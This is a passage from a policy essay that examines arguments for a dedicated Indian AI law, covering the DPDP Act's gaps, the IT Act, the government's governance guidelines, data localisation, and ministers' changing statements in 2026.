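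For the tailor, the Reserve Bank may well be the best of these. It already makes lenders and credit bureaus pay the complainant ₹100 a day if they take more than thirty days to resolve a complaint about a credit record. That would not cover her extra interest, but the DPDP Act provides no payment to victims. A job applicant rejected by a screening program has no comparable regulator.

Consumer law can award compensation, but it generally protects people who buy goods or services, and a bank could say that it provided the tailor with neither. Consumer law also applies poorly to software. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026) recommends that India update the legal definitions of "product" and "defect" to include AI systems, make companies disclose evidence, and base liability on who controls the system. Its control test is similar to Duggal's and would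 not need a new regulator.

Agrawal points out in *India's AI Mission has ₹10,371.92 crore but zero money for victims* that no dedicated statute allocates liability or compensation when government algorithms cause harm. She cites Dhuli Chand, an elderly man in Haryana whose pension stopped after official records wrongly listed him as dead. From May 2027, the accuracy duty in section 8(3) would apply to such a mistake unless the government had exempted the agency, but the victim could not recover the missing pension under the Act.

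The Data Protection Board is the obvious body to handle such complaints, but as of 14 November 2026 it still had no chairperson or members, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). A new authority could also go unstaffed. Even a fully staffed Board could do little for someone whom a bad model rejects using accurate data. That is the best reason to give some public body power over the models themselves, whether or not it is the one Duggal proposes.

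## Data protection law and the case for a separate AI law

Duggal wants a statute written for AI. No report shows him setting out the whole case for one in a single place. Most of it comes from his ANI interview of 20 May 2026, and the part about voluntary guidelines comes from his remarks of 10 September 2026. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. The Information Technology Act 2000 is "thoroughly inadequate" for AI.
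2. The DPDP Act is "not at all adequate" either.
3. Voluntary guidelines don't fill the gap, because people in India tend to act only when the law compels them.
4. India therefore needs a dedicated AI law.

### The Information Technology Act

The IT ministry disagrees with the first step. It told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the Act is "technology neutral" and applies to every computer, whether or not it uses AI, according to the committee's report to Parliament, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). This approach works well when a person uses AI as a tool. Someone who breaks into a hospital's records commits the same offence whether she types the commands herself or tells an AI agent to do it.

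It works less well if the agent breaks in without instructions. Section 66 of the Act makes unauthorised access a crime only when a person acts dishonestly or fraudulently, and the agent's owner may have had no such intent. As its main example of protection, the ministry told the committee that AI companies are liable under section 43A for careless handling of sensitive data, but the DPDP Act repeals that section in May 2027.

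The government has applied the old Act to AI through rules. Since February 2026, platforms such as X and Instagram have had to remove deepfakes within three hours when a court or competent authority flags them, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). This is a binding duty about AI, so "thoroughly inadequate" is an exaggeration. But rules can't go further than the Act that authorises them, and these govern platforms that carry other people's content, so they don't help a job applicant whom a screening program rejects.

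In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) objects instead that a single ministry writes these rules without a vote in Parliament and can reverse them just as easily. In March 2024 the ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models. It dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after the industry protested.

### Harms that involve no personal data

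The ministry also told the committee that the DPDP Act is "technology agnostic". It listed the Act's requirements for AI systems, including security, erasure and limits on purpose. The list is accurate and shows that "not at all adequate" goes too far. The ministry then praised the public data exclusion for making available "sizeable volumes of data for AI research", which is hard to reconcile with its statements elsewhere that scraping users' public data requires consent.

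According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, the committee said that the Act also regulates "aspects of profiling and bias". This overstates the Act's scope, since it has no general rule on profiling adults and does not mention bias. It does ban the tracking of children and advertising targeted at them, and it requires accurate data for decisions about people.

The larger limit is that the Act applies only to data about identifiable people, and many AI harms involve no such data. For example, the ministry told the committee about AI that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves. If such a program mistakes a fungus for an insect pest, a farmer may spray the wrong chemical and lose his harvest, and no personal data caused the loss. A fake video of a dam bursting could start a stampede without showing any real person. An AI agent could shut down a power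 station after reading only technical manuals.

Other cases are mixed. A fake video of a real woman is probably personal data, because it is about an identifiable person, so a company that makes one may need her consent. A hospital that uses AI to read chest X-rays must protect the scans, but it may have fully complied with the DPDP Act even if the program misses pneumonia in an accurate scan.

The government has acknowledged many such risks. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of national policy, lists cyberattacks, market concentration, loss of control over AI systems, and threats to critical infrastructure. Duggal is right that the DPDP Act can't serve as India's AI law, and amending it wouldn't change that as long as it remained a data protection law.

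### Whether voluntary guidelines work

The third step is known only from Chundawat's paraphrase, in which Duggal says that Indians seldom act unless a law obliges them to, and that recommendations and voluntary guidelines often come to nothing. Chundawat's report gives no evidence for this. There is one example in Duggal's May interview, where he asked for a cybersecurity law and called the national cybersecurity policy of 2013 "a mere paper tiger" that had not been implemented.

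The claim is too broad to describe a whole country. The permission requirement of March 2024 came in an advisory, and IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. Still, the Carnegie Endowment writes that the advisory "jolted the industry". Companies that depend on a ministry's goodwill may well take its advice seriously.

The government itself supports a narrower claim, that guidelines can't force an unwilling company to do anything. In its February 2026 summary, it admits that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that firms need "meaningful pressure to comply". It also recommends "mandating" human oversight in sensitive sectors and complaint systems that people can use. A guideline can't mandate either, so a regulator would need an existing legal power to do so, or Parliament would have to grant one.

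Passing a statute doesn't guarantee action, though, as the DPDP Act's long delay and empty Board show.

### The case for relying on existing laws

The policy that Duggal finds insufficient is the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the government released on 5 November 2025. They rest on seven principles, called sutras:

- trust is the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
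- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

Under the third sutra of the India AI Governance Guidelines, the government should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. The guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, and leave enforcement to each industry's regulators. On 19 December 2025 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of Parliament that a new "horizontal" AI law, covering all sectors, was not required "at this stage". His answer, published in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), lists the DPDP Act among the existing laws on which the guidelines rely.

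The best argument for this policy is that India has many more laws than the two Duggal criticised. The committee that drafted the guidelines also looked at consumer protection, competition, employment, copyright and criminal law, and concluded that these and other laws can already deal with many AI risks. The farmer might have a consumer claim against the company that sold him the crop program. If shops' pricing software keeps prices high, the competition regulator can investigate. Krishnamurthy's case for strong sector frameworks starts from the same point. The fourth step of Duggal's argument is the weakest, because two inadequate statutes don't prove the need for a new one. He would also have to show that the other laws fail, or that amending them would be worse than passing a new one.

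Timing also matters. The guidelines' action plan begins with voluntary frameworks and a search for gaps in the law. Amendments follow where the gaps require them, and new laws come last, as new risks and capabilities emerge. Meanwhile, a national database of AI incidents would show which harms happen in India. This order reduces the danger that Parliament writes detailed rules for a technology that has changed by the time they apply.

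India took about ten years to get from the *Puttaswamy* judgment to the DPDP Act's main duties. If work on an AI statute began in 2027 and took as long, the statute would bind companies in about 2037. The ministry, by contrast, could issue its deepfake rules without waiting for Parliament.

Still, amending laws one at a time is a poor way to create a right that people need in every sector. A person turned down by software has much the same interest in an explanation whether the software belongs to a bank, an employer or a welfare office, and a single statute could give her the same right against all three. The guidelines' drafters also saw an "urgent need" to review the law on matters such as liability between developers and those who use their systems. They disagree with Duggal mainly about when to legislate and in what form, and less about whether the law has gaps.

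### What the law should contain

Duggal has only outlined how AI should be regulated. In the ANI interview, he said that trade bodies want minimal regulation, and he seemed to agree. He warned that over-regulation would be "overkill" and asked the government to "make the rules of the land very, very clear". He also said that leaving AI entirely to market forces would be unsuitable, Asianet Newsable reported.

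Duggal wants a "customized approach" and says India should not blindly follow other countries' models. In September 2026 he said that no country had yet passed a law specifically on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and that India could set the standard for the Global South. He also wants the law to recognise that people have rights against AI.

Pattanaik also supports an AI Act but is more willing to borrow from the European Union. He would adopt its method of matching duties to the level of risk, combine it with India's public digital infrastructure, and learn from Europe's mistakes. He insists that the law hold the state to the same standard as business. His example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because a Telangana government system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name, and no law required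 an official to review the decision. Duggal's outline would be stronger if he specified whether the law would bind the government in such cases.

### Keeping data in India

Duggal's most specific request is for clear rules on data localisation. He told ANI that "we cannot have Indians' data going outside India to be used against them" or against the country's sovereignty, security and integrity.

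Under section 16 of the DPDP Act, a company may send personal data to any country unless the government issues a notification restricting transfers there. The section also preserves stricter rules in other laws. For example, since 2018 the Reserve Bank has required payment companies to store their payment data in India.

The DPDP Rules go further. Under rule 13(4), the government can, on a committee's recommendation, bar significant data fiduciaries from transferring specified personal data, and the traffic data about its flow, out of India. Rule 15 lets the government set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state or bodies under its control. Rule 15 comes closest to addressing Duggal's fear that others will use the data against India.

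From May 2027, the government could do much of what he asks by order, without an AI law. Duggal's complaint about clarity is still partly justified, because these powers are discretionary. A company deciding where to build its servers can't tell from the Act which countries or kinds of data the government will choose.

The powers also don't cover the data Duggal worried about in September 2025. What people publish about themselves falls outside the Act, so section 16 can't stop a developer from copying it to a server abroad. It is less clear whether section 16 covers what people type into chatbots. If a user in Pune types her medical history into a service that runs in the United States, the Act applies, because the company offers its service in India. But section 16 restricts transfers "by a Data Fiduciary", and the company could argue that the user sent the data herself.

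Storing data in India does not prevent its misuse. A company could train a model in Mumbai on Indian records and send only the finished model abroad. Localisation would also be expensive for a startup that rents computing power overseas, so it is hard to reconcile with the request for minimal regulation.

### Japan and El Salvador

In September 2025 Duggal raised the question of a "strong regulatory framework" for AI and said that countries such as Japan and El Salvador were "already working on regulations", The Mainstream reported. Both countries had passed AI laws by then, but neither law regulates AI strongly.

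Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes AI research and use. It creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate misuse and offer guidance, but the law contains no fines. El Salvador's law, from February 2025, also aims to promote AI, by setting up a national agency and offering legal protections to attract developers.

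These examples show that a country can pass a separate AI statute without imposing heavy duties, which suits Duggal's preference for minimal rules, but they don't support binding regulation. If he is right that Indians ignore what the law doesn't compel, a statute on the Japanese model would achieve little more than the guidelines he criticises. The European Union's AI Act, with its binding duties and large fines, would have been a better example of strong regulation, though critics of over-regulation usually have that sort of law in mind.

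### The government's change of position

For years the government saw no need for a separate AI law. In April 2023 the IT ministry told the lower house that it was not considering a law or regulating the growth of AI, according to The Kashmir Monitor's *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country*. Around the same time, the Carnegie Endowment notes, the ministry published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". That Act has made little progress. *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Singh, 2025) reported in December that S Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, still planned to rely on the DPDP Act and other existing laws.

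Pressure for a law grew in spring 2026. On 30 March the parliamentary committee recommended that the government explore comprehensive legislation against the misuse of AI. In April, Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that a new official body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, would argue for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of language models. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) says the group's mandate includes finding regulatory gaps and judging whether laws need amendment. People inside the state were already considering an AI law when Duggal called for one, speaking to ANI three weeks after Aryan's report.

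The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, changed his position in June. "I do think there is a requirement for a new law," he said, because AI had changed the world so much since 2000 (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). On 3 July Krishnan told reporters that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He said the ministry could prepare a draft but would not say when a law might appear.

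Their reasoning supports only part of Duggal's. Vaishnaw agreed that the Information Technology Act is too old for the job, while Krishnan thought existing provisions had so far been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes. Neither man blamed the DPDP Act in these reports.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. He wanted it to focus on safety, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), and said industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling AI's risks. According to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026), Vaishnaw also repeated that "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law" and called for technical solutions alongside legal ones. His remarks are compatible with either a statute that imposes firm duties or one that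 relies mostly on companies to regulate themselves.

Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, saying that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he neither explained what had changed the government's position nor set out draft obligations for the industries he named.

The consultation paper was due by 7 November. A month later the ministry had still not released it and cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This explanation gives some support to the fear that an AI law would quickly become outdated. But the models will keep changing however long the ministry waits, so it could use the same reason to postpone a bill indefinitely.
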